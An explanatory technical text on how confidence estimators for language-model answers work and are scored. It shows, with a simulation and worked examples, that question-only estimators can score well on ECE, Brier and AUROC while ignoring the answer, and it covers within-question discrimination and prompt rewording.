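# Evaluating confidence estimates of language models when prompts and answers vary

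## Confidence estimators and how they are usually scored

A confidence estimator assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a large language model's answer to estimate how likely the answer is to be correct. Large language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Their wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones, so users can tell little about whether an answer is correct from the text alone.

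A confidence estimate matters because a person or another program acts on it. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, had deferral in mind, where the system hands the question to a human expert if confidence falls below some threshold. The same threshold can make a system abstain, or pass the question from a small, cheap model to a stronger one, which engineers call a cascade. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, add the choice among several candidate answers to one question. Abstention can work fairly well if the estimator only identifies the risky questions, but choosing among candidates requires confidences that differ between answers to the same question. An estimator that never takes the answer as input cannot provide them.

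Xia and colleagues write an estimator as a function, c = f(y, x, t), where c is the confidence, y the answer, x the question and t the prompt, meaning the instruction that accompanies the question (for example, "answer with as few words as possible"). Several well-known estimators omit one of these three inputs, and much of their behaviour follows from which one they omit.

### Decoding and meaning

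At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer, apart from numerical noise. Sampling draws a token at random after rescaling each probability p in proportion to p^(1/T), where T is the temperature. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At T = 0.7, probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 become roughly 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05, and as T approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable complete answer, because it picks each token without comparing the continuations that could follow. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that opens "Pluto is the". "Smallest" is a plausible next word, since Pluto used to be the smallest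 planet, but few true sentences begin "Pluto is the smallest".

Ten sampled answers to a question about the highest mountain might include "Everest", "Mount Everest" and "K2". The first two are semantically equivalent, meaning they say the same thing in different words. In their 2023 work on semantic uncertainty, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar used an entailment classifier and counted two answers as equivalent if each implied the other. Xia and colleagues instead instruct a language model, GPT-4o, to compare answers while ignoring length, phrasing and hedges, so that "I'm pretty sure it's X" and "X" count as one answer. Correctness is judged in the same way: an answer is correct if it is equivalent to the dataset's reference answer.

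Equivalent answers affect confidence estimates because a model divides its probability among different wordings. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which are both correct but split the probability between them. A low probability for one wording may therefore mean that the model is uncertain about the fact, or only that the answer can be worded in several ways.

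### What each estimator takes as input

Token probabilities are the cheapest material, since the model computes them anyway. Sequence likelihood averages their logarithms over the n tokens of the answer, and exponentiating the average brings the result back to the range from 0 to 1:

$$c = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\Big)$$

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 has a raw probability of 0.43 and a sequence likelihood of 0.76. Without the division by n, long answers would score low merely for being long. Azaria and Mitchell note that sentence probability also depends on how common the words are, which the division does not correct. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, a study of mathematical reasoning, found that in long chains of reasoning, individual token probabilities can be highly saturated, meaning they cluster at the extreme of the scale,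 and that patterns across the whole chain are a more reliable signal. Each token's probability depends on the question, the prompt and the tokens before it, so sequence likelihood uses all three arguments of f.

*Are Generative Models Underconfident?* (Dinh and Niehues, 2025) proposes boosted probability for tasks such as translation, where a low token probability often means only that several next words would do equally well. At each step, the method sorts the token probabilities from high to low and finds the last steep drop, meaning one that exceeds both a set share of the higher value (30 or 40 per cent) and a fixed floor (0.01 or 0.1). The tokens above the drop form the dominant cluster. A chosen token inside the cluster gets the cluster's total probability, and a token outside it keeps its own. The answer's score is the average of these values over its tokens. For example, if the probabilities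 are 0.34, 0.30, 0.26 and then 0.02 five times, a share of 30 per cent and a floor of 0.1 put the cut after the third token, so any of the first three scores 0.90.

Averaged over the tasks tested, the correlation with reference measures of quality was 0.293 for boosted probability and 0.085 for plain sequence probability. Plain sequence probability is a weak baseline because it is the raw product of token probabilities, with no correction for length. The mean entropy of the token distributions, another baseline that needs little compute, reached 0.222. Boosted probability can also hide a model's doubt on short factual questions. If a model gives two different years a probability of 0.45 each, both receive a score of 0.90. Xia and colleagues report results consistent with this problem. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.58 for boosted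 probability and 0.39 for sequence likelihood.

Platt scaling, a method from 1999, adjusts a raw score p by computing c = σ(ap + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve and the constants a and b are fitted to answers whose correctness is known. If a is positive, the answers keep their ranking, but the distances between their scores change. In one case from Xia and colleagues, sequence likelihoods of 0.59 and 0.82 became 0.67 and 0.73.

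The next two estimators ask the model a second question. For P(True), Kadavath and colleagues show the model the question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and record the probability of the "True" option. In their experiments, with models of up to 52 billion parameters, the basic version was poorly calibrated and typically stayed near 0.5. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved calibration, as did listing five sampled answers to the same question before the one being judged. They suspected that models find their own samples harder to judge than answers from elsewhere, because a model's samples tend to lie close to its own boundary between valid and invalid answers. P(True) remains a standard baseline. Xia and colleagues use the plain form, without sampled alternatives, and normalise the probability of "True".

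Verbalised confidence is the number or phrase, such as "highly likely", that a model gives in reply to a confidence prompt after its answer. The method needs no token probabilities, so it works with commercial models that expose only text. Tian and colleagues compared such replies with token probabilities for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, all fine-tuned on human feedback, and found the replies typically better calibrated, often with half the calibration error. Verbalised confidence did less well in a later study. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models on four question-answering datasets, and verbalised confidence won the fewest comparisons of any method.

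Another family of estimators trains a separate, small model on text alone. An early example is APRICOT, introduced in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (2024). It groups related questions, measures the target model's accuracy in each group and trains the small model to predict those accuracies. Calib1, which *Influences on LLM Calibration* introduced under the name Calib-1, instead uses the correctness of each answer as the target. It feeds the question and answer, joined by a separator, into BERT, a compact text encoder, and a classification layer converts BERT's output into a probability. Xia and colleagues train it with focal loss, which multiplies the ordinary classification loss by (1 − q)², where q is the probability the classifier currently gives to the true label. An example at q = 0.5 is therefore weighted 25 times as heavily as one at q = 0.9. Because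 Calib1 receives neither the prompt nor any information about the target model's internals, a reworded prompt can change its output only by changing the text of the answer.

A model's internal states are the activation vectors it computes at every token and layer. P(IK), short for "probability that I know", uses the states at the end of the question, before any answer exists, so every answer to a question under one prompt gets the same P(IK). To train it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and used the share of correct answers as the target. They fine-tuned the whole model along with the new output, whereas Xia and colleagues freeze the model and fit a single linear layer, which takes much less compute. Kadavath and colleagues also acknowledged that the probe might learn how hard a question is in general rather than whether this model knows the answer. Their probe, trained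 on trivia, separated known from unknown trivia questions well but generalized only partly to other tasks, where it was poorly calibrated.

SAPLMA, by Azaria and Mitchell, uses a language model's activations at the end of a text to judge whether the text is true. They fed a model true and false statements on six topics, recorded the activations, and trained a network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units to tell them apart, always testing on a topic absent from training. Accuracy averaged 71 to 83 per cent depending on the model, where guessing gives 50. In question answering, SAPLMA uses the activations at the last token of the answer, which also contain some information about the question. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false output, includes SAPLMA as a baseline with a slightly smaller network. Both that benchmark (by default) and Xia and colleagues take the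 activations from the final layer. In the original experiments with OPT-6.7b, one of the two models tested, accuracy was 64 per cent with the final layer and 71 per cent with the 20th of 32 layers, so current comparisons may understate the method's accuracy.

Sriramanan and colleagues introduced the hidden score and the attention score in 2024. Each reduces a whole sequence to one number. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) defines the hidden score as the logarithm of the determinant of a matrix built from the hidden-state vectors, divided by the length of the sequence. It measures the volume that the vectors span, which tends to be larger for false output. The attention score applies the same operation to the attention matrix, which contains the weights each token gives to itself and to earlier tokens. This matrix is triangular, so its determinant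 is the product of its diagonal entries, and the score depends only on how much each token attends to itself. Xia and colleagues compute related statistics about 70 per cent of the way up the model and map them to confidences by logistic regression. The answer's tokens contribute to the result, but their effect is diluted in a single summary. The attention score now trails newer methods as a detector. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), it scored 0.743 on a set of mathematical word problems with a small Llama model, while the best attention-based probe scored 0.845.

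Sampling-based estimators need no training and no access to the model's internals. They sample many answers and use the share that agree in meaning as the confidence. If seven of ten samples mean "Everest" and three mean "K2", the two answers get confidences of 0.7 and 0.3. This takes ten generations instead of one. Confidence depends only on how often an answer's meaning recurs, so two contradictory answers that are equally frequent receive the same confidence. Xia and colleagues exclude these estimators because their own measures already compare several samples, though other kinds of tests suit these estimators.

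| Estimator | Question | Answer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | yes, as context | yes | probabilities of the answer's tokens |
| Boosted probability | yes, as context | yes | the full distribution at each token |
| Platt scaling | through the raw score | through the raw score | sequence likelihood, labelled answers |
| P(True) | yes | yes | the probability of "True" |
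| Verbalised confidence | yes | yes | text only |
| Calib1 | yes | yes | text, labelled answers |
| P(IK) | yes | no | hidden states, labelled answers |
| SAPLMA | through the hidden state | yes, at its last token | hidden states, labelled answers |
| Attention and hidden scores | through the internal states | yes, in summary | internal states, labelled answers |
| Sampling-based | yes | through its frequency | many generations |

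### Three scores on eight answers

The usual scores all start from the same list. For each of N answers it holds the confidence c_i and the correctness z_i, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Prompts and wordings do not appear in it. Here is such a list, with invented values:

| Answer | Confidence | Correct | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.0225 |
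| 3 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.6400 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.0900 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.1600 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.2500 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0100 |

Calibration means that stated confidence matches the share of correct answers: of all answers at 0.8, about 80 per cent should be right. The expected calibration error (ECE) estimates the mismatch by sorting the answers into M bins of similar confidence and comparing, in each bin B_m, the mean confidence with the accuracy:

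$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

If eight answers fall into four bins of two, with mean confidences of 0.90, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.20 and accuracies of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the gaps are 0.10, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.20, and the ECE is their average, 0.15. The ECE depends heavily on the choice of bins: for the same answers, two bins of four give 0.10, and eight bins of one give 0.325. Papers also define ECE differently. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers and average the absolute gaps, while *Influences on LLM Calibration* describes an average of squared gaps. ECEs from different papers may therefore not be the same quantity.

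The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

The last column of the table sums to 1.265, which gives a score of 0.158. About half of that comes from answer 3, the confident mistake. A constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25 on any dataset, which makes it a useful reference point. In general, though, the score also depends on how often the model is right. If 90 per cent of the answers are correct, a constant confidence of 0.9 scores 0.09 without using any information about individual answers. Kadavath and colleagues warn of the same effect on a mathematics test where most answers were wrong and confidence was low throughout.

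AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, that is, whether correct answers rank above wrong ones. It equals the probability that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. With P the set of correct answers and Q the set of wrong ones,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|P||Q|}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in Q}\Big(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\Big)$$

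Pairing each of the four correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 16 pairs. Answers 1 and 2 have higher confidence than all four wrong answers, while answers 4 and 5 have higher confidence than all except answer 3. The correct answer ranks higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875; chance level is 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving every confidence in the table leaves it at 0.875, while the ECE, with the same four bins, rises from 0.15 to 0.25. In Xia and colleagues' averages on PopQA, Platt scaling likewise left the AUROC of sequence likelihood at 0.84 while lowering its ECE from 0.39 to 0.28.

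### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a loss to each pair of stated confidence and outcome. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose an answer is correct with true probability p and the estimator states q. The expected loss is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

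The estimate q does not affect the second term, and the first is zero only at q = p. Expected absolute error, by contrast, is generally not minimized at q = p. With p = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while stating 1 gives only 0.30, so exaggerating improves the score. With eight bins of one answer each, the ECE equals the mean absolute error.

ECE also has a problem with larger bins, which Xia and colleagues repeat as an objection: a trivial predictor can reach the minimum ECE, just as the true probabilities can. An estimator that assigns 0.5 to each of the eight answers puts them all in one bin, where half are correct. Its ECE is 0, better than the 0.15 of the estimator in the table, although it does not separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The Brier score (0.25 against 0.158) and the AUROC (0.5 against 0.875) both favor the estimator in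 the table. On a finite test set, the constant estimator can even have a lower ECE than one that assigns every answer its true probability, because chance leaves small gaps between confidence and accuracy in the latter's bins.

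## How an estimator can score well while ignoring the answer

An estimator that always reports a confidence of 0.5 is easy to detect because its AUROC is at chance level. It is harder to detect an estimator whose confidence varies between questions but is the same for every answer to a given question. Xia and colleagues built a small simulation to show how well such an estimator does on the usual scores.

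### The simulation

The simulation involves no language model. Each of 100,000 questions has a probability p of a correct answer, and p is uniform between 0 and 1, so some questions are nearly hopeless and others nearly certain. Each question gets ten answers, and each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the other nine. Four estimators then assign confidences to the resulting million answers:

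- The oracle gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one.
- The constant estimator gives all ten answers to a question the same confidence, namely that question's p. It contains perfect information about the question and none about the answer.
- The random estimator gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of whether the answer is correct.
- The dataset average gives every answer 0.5, the mean of p.

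| Estimator | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constant per question | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Dataset average | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Xia and colleagues propose the measures in the last two columns. Stability is high when answers with the same meaning get similar confidences. Sensitivity is high when confidence differs more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. The simulation treats all correct answers to a question as having one meaning and all wrong answers as having another.

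The constant estimator has the best Brier score and AUROC of any estimator except the oracle, and its ECE is almost perfect. Its sensitivity of zero is the only result that distinguishes it from an estimator that takes the answer into account.

The scores follow from the means of p and p². When p is uniform, these are 1/2 and 1/3, so the mean of p(1 − p) is 1/6.

The constant estimator has an exact ECE of 0, because among the answers with confidence p, a share p is correct. The 0.01 in the table presumably comes from the finite sample and its bins. Since the confidence equals the true probability, the expected squared error for a question is p(1 − p), and averaging over questions gives a Brier score of 1/6, or 0.167.

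The AUROC takes one more step. Correct answers come mostly from easy questions and wrong answers mostly from hard ones. Among correct answers, p therefore has density 2p, and among wrong answers it has density 2(1 − p). The probability that a wrong answer comes from a question with p below some value u is 2u − u², so the probability that a random correct answer has the higher confidence is

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \int_0^1 2u\,(2u-u^2)\,du = \frac{4}{3}-\frac{1}{2} = \frac{5}{6}$$

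The random estimator gives every answer a confidence of either 0 or 1. Of the answers that get a 1, the fraction that are correct is the mean of p² divided by the mean of p, which is 2/3. Of the answers that get a 0, it is (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3. In both groups, accuracy differs from confidence by 1/3, so the ECE is 1/3. The squared error is 1 when confidence and correctness disagree and 0 otherwise. They disagree with probability 2 × 1/6, so the Brier score is also 1/3. A correct answer gets a 1 with probability 2/3, and a wrong answer does with probability 1/3. If we pair a correct answer with a wrong one, the correct answer has the higher confidence in 4/9 of pairs and ties in another 4/9. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3.

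### Easy questions against hard ones

Within a single question, the constant estimator gives correct and wrong answers the same confidence, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The random estimator's AUROC within a question also averages 0.5, because its draws are independent of which answers are correct. All the discrimination in the table's second and third rows therefore comes from distinguishing easy questions from hard ones.

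The pooled AUROC cannot reveal this because almost none of its comparisons are between answers to the same question. In the simulation, it compares about 500,000 correct answers with about 500,000 wrong ones, which makes 250 billion pairs. Only 1.5 million of these, or six in a million, pair answers to the same question, an average of 15 pairs per question.

The effect can appear in a small dataset. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) describes two questions with ten responses each, where the AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty responses and 0.5 within each question. Nine correct answers to the first question and one to the second would produce these figures if all answers to the same question had the same confidence, and that confidence was higher for the first question. There are 100 ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. In 81 of these pairs, the correct answer is to the first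 question and the wrong answer is to the second, so the correct answer has the higher confidence. Another 18 are ties within a question, which count as half, and one is in the wrong order. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.9.

The AUROC of a question-level estimator therefore also depends heavily on the dataset. An estimator that returns the exact p for each question would have an AUROC of 0.5 if every question had the same p, and an AUROC of 1 if the model always answered some questions correctly and never answered the rest correctly. A tester can thus raise the AUROC of such an estimator, without changing the estimator, by adding many very easy and very hard questions to the benchmark.

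### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score does register that the constant estimator falls short of the oracle. A standard decomposition shows where the shortfall lies. Let o(c) be the share of correct answers among those with confidence c, and let ō be the share of correct answers overall. For the answers with confidence c, the expected squared error is (c − o(c))² + o(c)(1 − o(c)), by the same algebra that makes the Brier score proper. Averaging over all answers and rearranging the second term gives

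$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(c-o(c))^2\big]}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(o(c)-\bar{o})^2\big]}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is the squared calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how well the estimator separates answers into groups with different accuracies. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right.

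In the simulation, uncertainty is 1/4 for every estimator. The oracle's resolution is also 1/4, which brings its Brier score down to 0. The constant estimator has perfect reliability and a resolution of 1/12, the variance of p. No estimator that depends only on the question can do better. The variance of correctness is 1/4, of which 1/12 lies between questions and 1/6 between answers to the same question. An estimator that ignores the answer cannot explain the variance between answers.

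The decomposition still does not show which of the two parts an estimator's resolution comes from. Suppose a hypothetical fifth estimator is a noisy checker that classifies each answer as right or wrong. It is correct 79 per cent of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong and whether the question is easy or hard. It gives a confidence of 0.79 to answers it classifies as right and 0.21 to the others.

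| Estimator | Reliability | Resolution | Brier | AUROC, pooled | AUROC within a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constant per question | 0 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Noisy checker | 0 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Dataset average | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0.111 | 0.028 | 0.333 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The constant estimator and the noisy checker have the same ECE and Brier score, and the constant estimator has the higher pooled AUROC, so a tester with only these three scores would prefer the constant estimator. But given one correct and one wrong answer to the same question, the checker ranks the correct one higher in 79 per cent of cases, counting ties as half, while the constant estimator does no better than chance.

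### P(IK) as a real example

P(IK), the probe that uses only the question, closely resembles the constant estimator. Kadavath and colleagues trained it on the share of correct samples, which estimates the simulation's p.

On PopQA, Xia and colleagues report that P(IK) has an ECE of 0.08, a Brier score of 0.16 and an AUROC of 0.82, but a sensitivity of 0.00, averaged over the language models they tested. The Brier score and AUROC are almost those of the constant estimator in the simulation, although the match is partly a coincidence, since p need not be uniformly distributed over real questions. The models are also wrong more often on PopQA than on the other datasets. If they answered 30 per cent of questions correctly, a constant confidence of 0.3 would have a Brier score of 0.21.

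On PopQA, P(IK) even beats P(True), a method that reads the answer, on the usual scores. P(True) has an ECE of 0.33, a Brier score of 0.32 and an AUROC of 0.80, but a sensitivity of 0.25. Comparing ECE and Brier scores somewhat favours P(IK), because it learns from labelled answers and P(True) does not. P(IK) also has its highest AUROC on PopQA. On the other three datasets, its AUROC is between 0.64 and 0.68.

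In one of Xia and colleagues' cases, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters was asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. It answered "Convex", "Concave lens" and "Concave" in different samples, and P(IK) was 0.90 for all three, although "Convex" is wrong. Because of this zero sensitivity, a user who sees "Convex" with a confidence of 0.90 cannot tell that the opposite answer would have received the same number.

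An estimator of this kind may also contain less information about the model than its scores suggest. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that hallucinations (fluent but false output) can often be predicted from cues in the question, such as an obscure topic that is hard for most models. The paper measures this influence with the Approximate Question-side Effect. After controlling for it, the paper finds that models' awareness of their own knowledge contributes substantially less to these predictions than earlier work reported. This weakness is separate from ignoring the answer, since the constant estimator in the simulation ignores the answer but has the exact p of the model under test. A probe that relies on topic alone has only a rough guess at p.

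### Grouping loss

Statisticians had described the general problem before anyone applied it to language models. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, of whom 60 per cent have cancer. It could be that everyone in one half of the group has cancer and 20 per cent of the other half do. The classifier would still be perfectly calibrated, because calibration depends only on the average and the errors in the two halves cancel.

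They call the resulting loss the grouping loss, a term from earlier work by Kull and Flach. Let Q be the true probability of a positive outcome given everything in the input. Any strictly proper scoring rule then splits into three parts, which for the Brier score are

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(c-o(c))^2\big]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(o(c)-Q)^2\big]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[Q(1-Q)\big]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

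The grouping loss is the variance of Q among cases that share a confidence. In the cancer example it is 0.4² = 0.16. The irreducible loss is what remains when the estimator states Q exactly.

For language models, the grouping loss depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the question alone, Q equals p in the simulation, so the constant estimator has no grouping loss and its entire Brier score of 1/6 is irreducible. If the input includes the answer, it normally determines whether the answer is correct, so Q is either 0 or 1 and the entire 1/6 is grouping loss. Grouping loss therefore penalizes an estimator for ignoring the answer only if the tester counts the answer as part of the input.

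The grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody observes Q, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues compute a lower bound. They take cases with similar confidence, divide them into regions according to their other features, and measure how much the accuracy varies between regions. If cases with confidence 0.7 divide into two equal regions with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, the bound is 0.1² = 0.01. This is only a lower bound because it misses variation inside each region. Putting different confidences into one bin adds artificial variation, which they estimate and subtract. With this method they found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language classifiers, notably when the test data differed from the training data.

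Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, then applied the idea to generated answers. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and computed confidence with SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer for contradictions with other sampled answers. Over all people, confidence was close to accuracy. The match was satisfactory for Americans and French people, but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. To fix this, they calibrate each subgroup separately.

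Their numerical estimates of the grouping loss are small, which fits a measure that averages over everyone and so gives little weight to a severe error in a small group. For Mistral-7B and SelfCheckGPT on birth dates, the estimate is 0.002, out of a Brier score of 0.114. (Some of the Brier scores in the same table exceed 1.5, so they presumably add the squared errors for "correct" and "incorrect", which doubles the values of the formula used here.)

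However, neither the subgroups nor the estimates address the failure in the simulation. Chen and colleagues form their groups from facts about the person in the question, or from the model's internal representation of the question. Comparing these groups can reveal that an estimator treats Indian and French people differently, but not that it gives the same confidence to two contradictory birth dates for one person, because both answers fall into the same group.

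### Comparing answers to the same question

A direct test compares an estimator's confidence in correct and wrong answers to the same question. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) needed such a test for the method they present in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*. Standard self-consistency samples many chains of reasoning for a question and returns the most frequent final answer. Their variant, confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC), gives more weight to samples with higher confidence and returns the answer with the largest total weight.

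Weighting votes by confidence, as CISC does, can reduce the number of samples needed. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time and there is only one possible wrong answer, a plain majority vote needs about 40 samples to reach 90 per cent accuracy. If correct answers count twice as much as wrong ones, fewer than ten samples are enough. But if an estimator gives every answer to a question the same confidence, every sample has the same weight and CISC becomes a plain majority vote.

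Taubenfeld and colleagues give the example of a model that answers easy questions correctly 95 per cent of the time and hard ones 5 per cent of the time. An estimator that assigns 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one is perfectly calibrated. With equal numbers of both kinds, its AUROC is 0.95 and its Brier score is 0.0475. It is still useless for CISC because it gives every answer to the same question the same confidence.

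They therefore define within-question discrimination (WQD). For each question q, let R⁺ be the set of correct samples and R⁻ the set of wrong ones. Then

$$\mathrm{WQD} = \frac{\sum_q \sum_{a\in R_q^+}\sum_{b\in R_q^-}\mathbf{1}[c(a)>c(b)]}{\sum_q |R_q^+|\,|R_q^-|}$$

This is the share of pairs, each taken from a single question, in which the correct sample has the higher confidence. The formula as written counts a tie as a failure, so the constant estimator would get 0 instead of 50 per cent, the chance level to which Taubenfeld and colleagues compare their results. Counting ties as half, as AUROC does, restores that chance level.

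If every pair counts equally, questions of medium difficulty dominate the score. With 30 samples per question, a question with 15 correct answers contributes 225 pairs, while one with 29 correct answers contributes 29. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* instead computes an AUROC for each question and averages these with equal weight, which adds noise because questions with few pairs count as much as the others. Both versions drop questions whose answers are all correct or all wrong. In the simulation, which has ten answers per question, this removes 2/11 of the questions, or 18 per cent.

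Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine open models on four reasoning datasets, with 30 samples per question. The next table shows their averages. They fitted one temperature to the confidences before computing ECE and Brier score. The last column shows the saving in samples when CISC uses ten. For example, plain self-consistency needed 18.6 samples on average to match CISC using P(True) with ten samples.

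| Confidence method | WQD | ECE | Brier | Samples saved by CISC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 62.3% | 0.030 | 0.182 | 46% |
| Sequence likelihood | 59.0% | 0.090 | 0.192 | 31% |
| Verbalised, 0 to 100 | 56.1% | 0.046 | 0.173 | 30% |
| Verbalised, 0 or 1 | 52.2% | 0.005 | 0.187 | 10% |

The method with the lowest ECE saves the fewest samples. It can output only two confidence values, which makes it easy to match confidence to accuracy. WQD ranks the four methods in the order of their savings, though a random ordering would do so once in 24 times. The usual scores do not completely reverse that order, since P(True) is second best both on those scores and in savings. Still, the result shows that a low ECE is not evidence that a method is useful for choosing among answers.

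The WQD values are modest. Even P(True) gives the wrong answer at least as much confidence as the correct one in almost four of ten pairs. Its results for individual models and datasets ranged from 53.5 per cent, for the largest Qwen model on a set of varied reasoning tasks, to 81.4 per cent, for a Mistral model with 22 billion parameters on school mathematics. All were above 50 per cent, so P(True) contains some information about the particular answer.

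Later work supports the view that real estimators capture more than question difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares correct and incorrect attempts only when their questions have the same difficulty score. Across nine benchmarks and four models, verbalised confidence reached an AUROC of 0.74 under this restriction, and the paper's own best confidence score reached 0.79. This lead of 0.05 was 0.08 without the restriction, so part of the advantage came from recognising hard questions. The control is weaker than WQD because two questions with the same difficulty score may still differ in other ways that affect confidence.

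### When a question-level estimator is enough

An estimator that assigns confidence independently of the answer can still be informative for some uses, although Xia and colleagues call such an estimator uninformative in practice. Suppose a system gives one answer per question, under a fixed prompt, and must decide whether to show the answer or defer to a human. It never has to choose between answers to the same question, so the within-question AUROC has no bearing on the result. With the constant estimator from the simulation and a threshold of 0.8, the system answers 20 per cent of the questions, and 90 per cent of those answers are right. The noisy checker cannot reach that accuracy, since even the answers it rates highest are right only 79 per cent of the time.

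A question-level estimator has a further advantage in a cascade, because P(IK) is available before the model has generated an answer. The system can therefore send a hard question straight to a stronger model and skip the first attempt. Xia and colleagues themselves consider the traditional calibration metrics sufficient where prompts are fixed and answers vary little.

But the noisy checker does better than the constant estimator when the system must choose one of ten sampled answers. The constant estimator gives all ten the same confidence, so the chosen answer is correct 50 per cent of the time, the same as without a confidence estimate. Choosing at random among the answers that the noisy checker classifies as right, or among all ten if there are none, raises this to about 70 per cent. The oracle reaches 91 per cent, since one question in eleven has no correct answer among its ten. Reranking,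 weighted voting and reward models, which score a model's outputs during training, all depend on this kind of choice.

Changing the prompt can cause the same failure even when each user sees only one answer. Xia and colleagues reworded the instruction in ten ways on PopQA, and the answer kept its original meaning in only 64 per cent of cases on average. When a new wording turns a correct answer into a wrong one, an estimator that depends only on the question gives the same confidence as before. P(IK) can change with the instruction, because it is computed from internal states that the instruction can alter, but it still does not take the new answer into account. If the new prompt makes the model less accurate overall, a probe fitted to answers under the old prompt will tend to be overconfident.

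## Preparing the test: rewording prompts, sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

To measure robustness, the tester has the model answer each question once under each of several prompts. To measure stability and sensitivity, the tester has it answer each question several times under one prompt. In both cases, the tester must then decide which answers mean the same thing, and mistakes at that step affect all three measures.

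### Choosing what to reword

A tester can reword the answering prompt, the confidence prompt or the question. Xia and colleagues reword the answering prompt in their main test because every estimator depends on it, either directly or through the resulting answer. They use ten versions, five with the wording "answer the question" and five with "provide an answer". Each version also includes one of five instructions to be brief: give only the answer with no other words or explanation, give no explanation, give only the answer, keep the answer as short as possible, or use minimal words.

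These changes are mild. None of the ten prompts adds examples, gives the model a role or asks for a longer reply. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to write stronger rewordings that keep the meaning identical for every question in four datasets. A good result on their test therefore applies only to small edits to an instruction. Testers whose users write very different prompts need a wider set.

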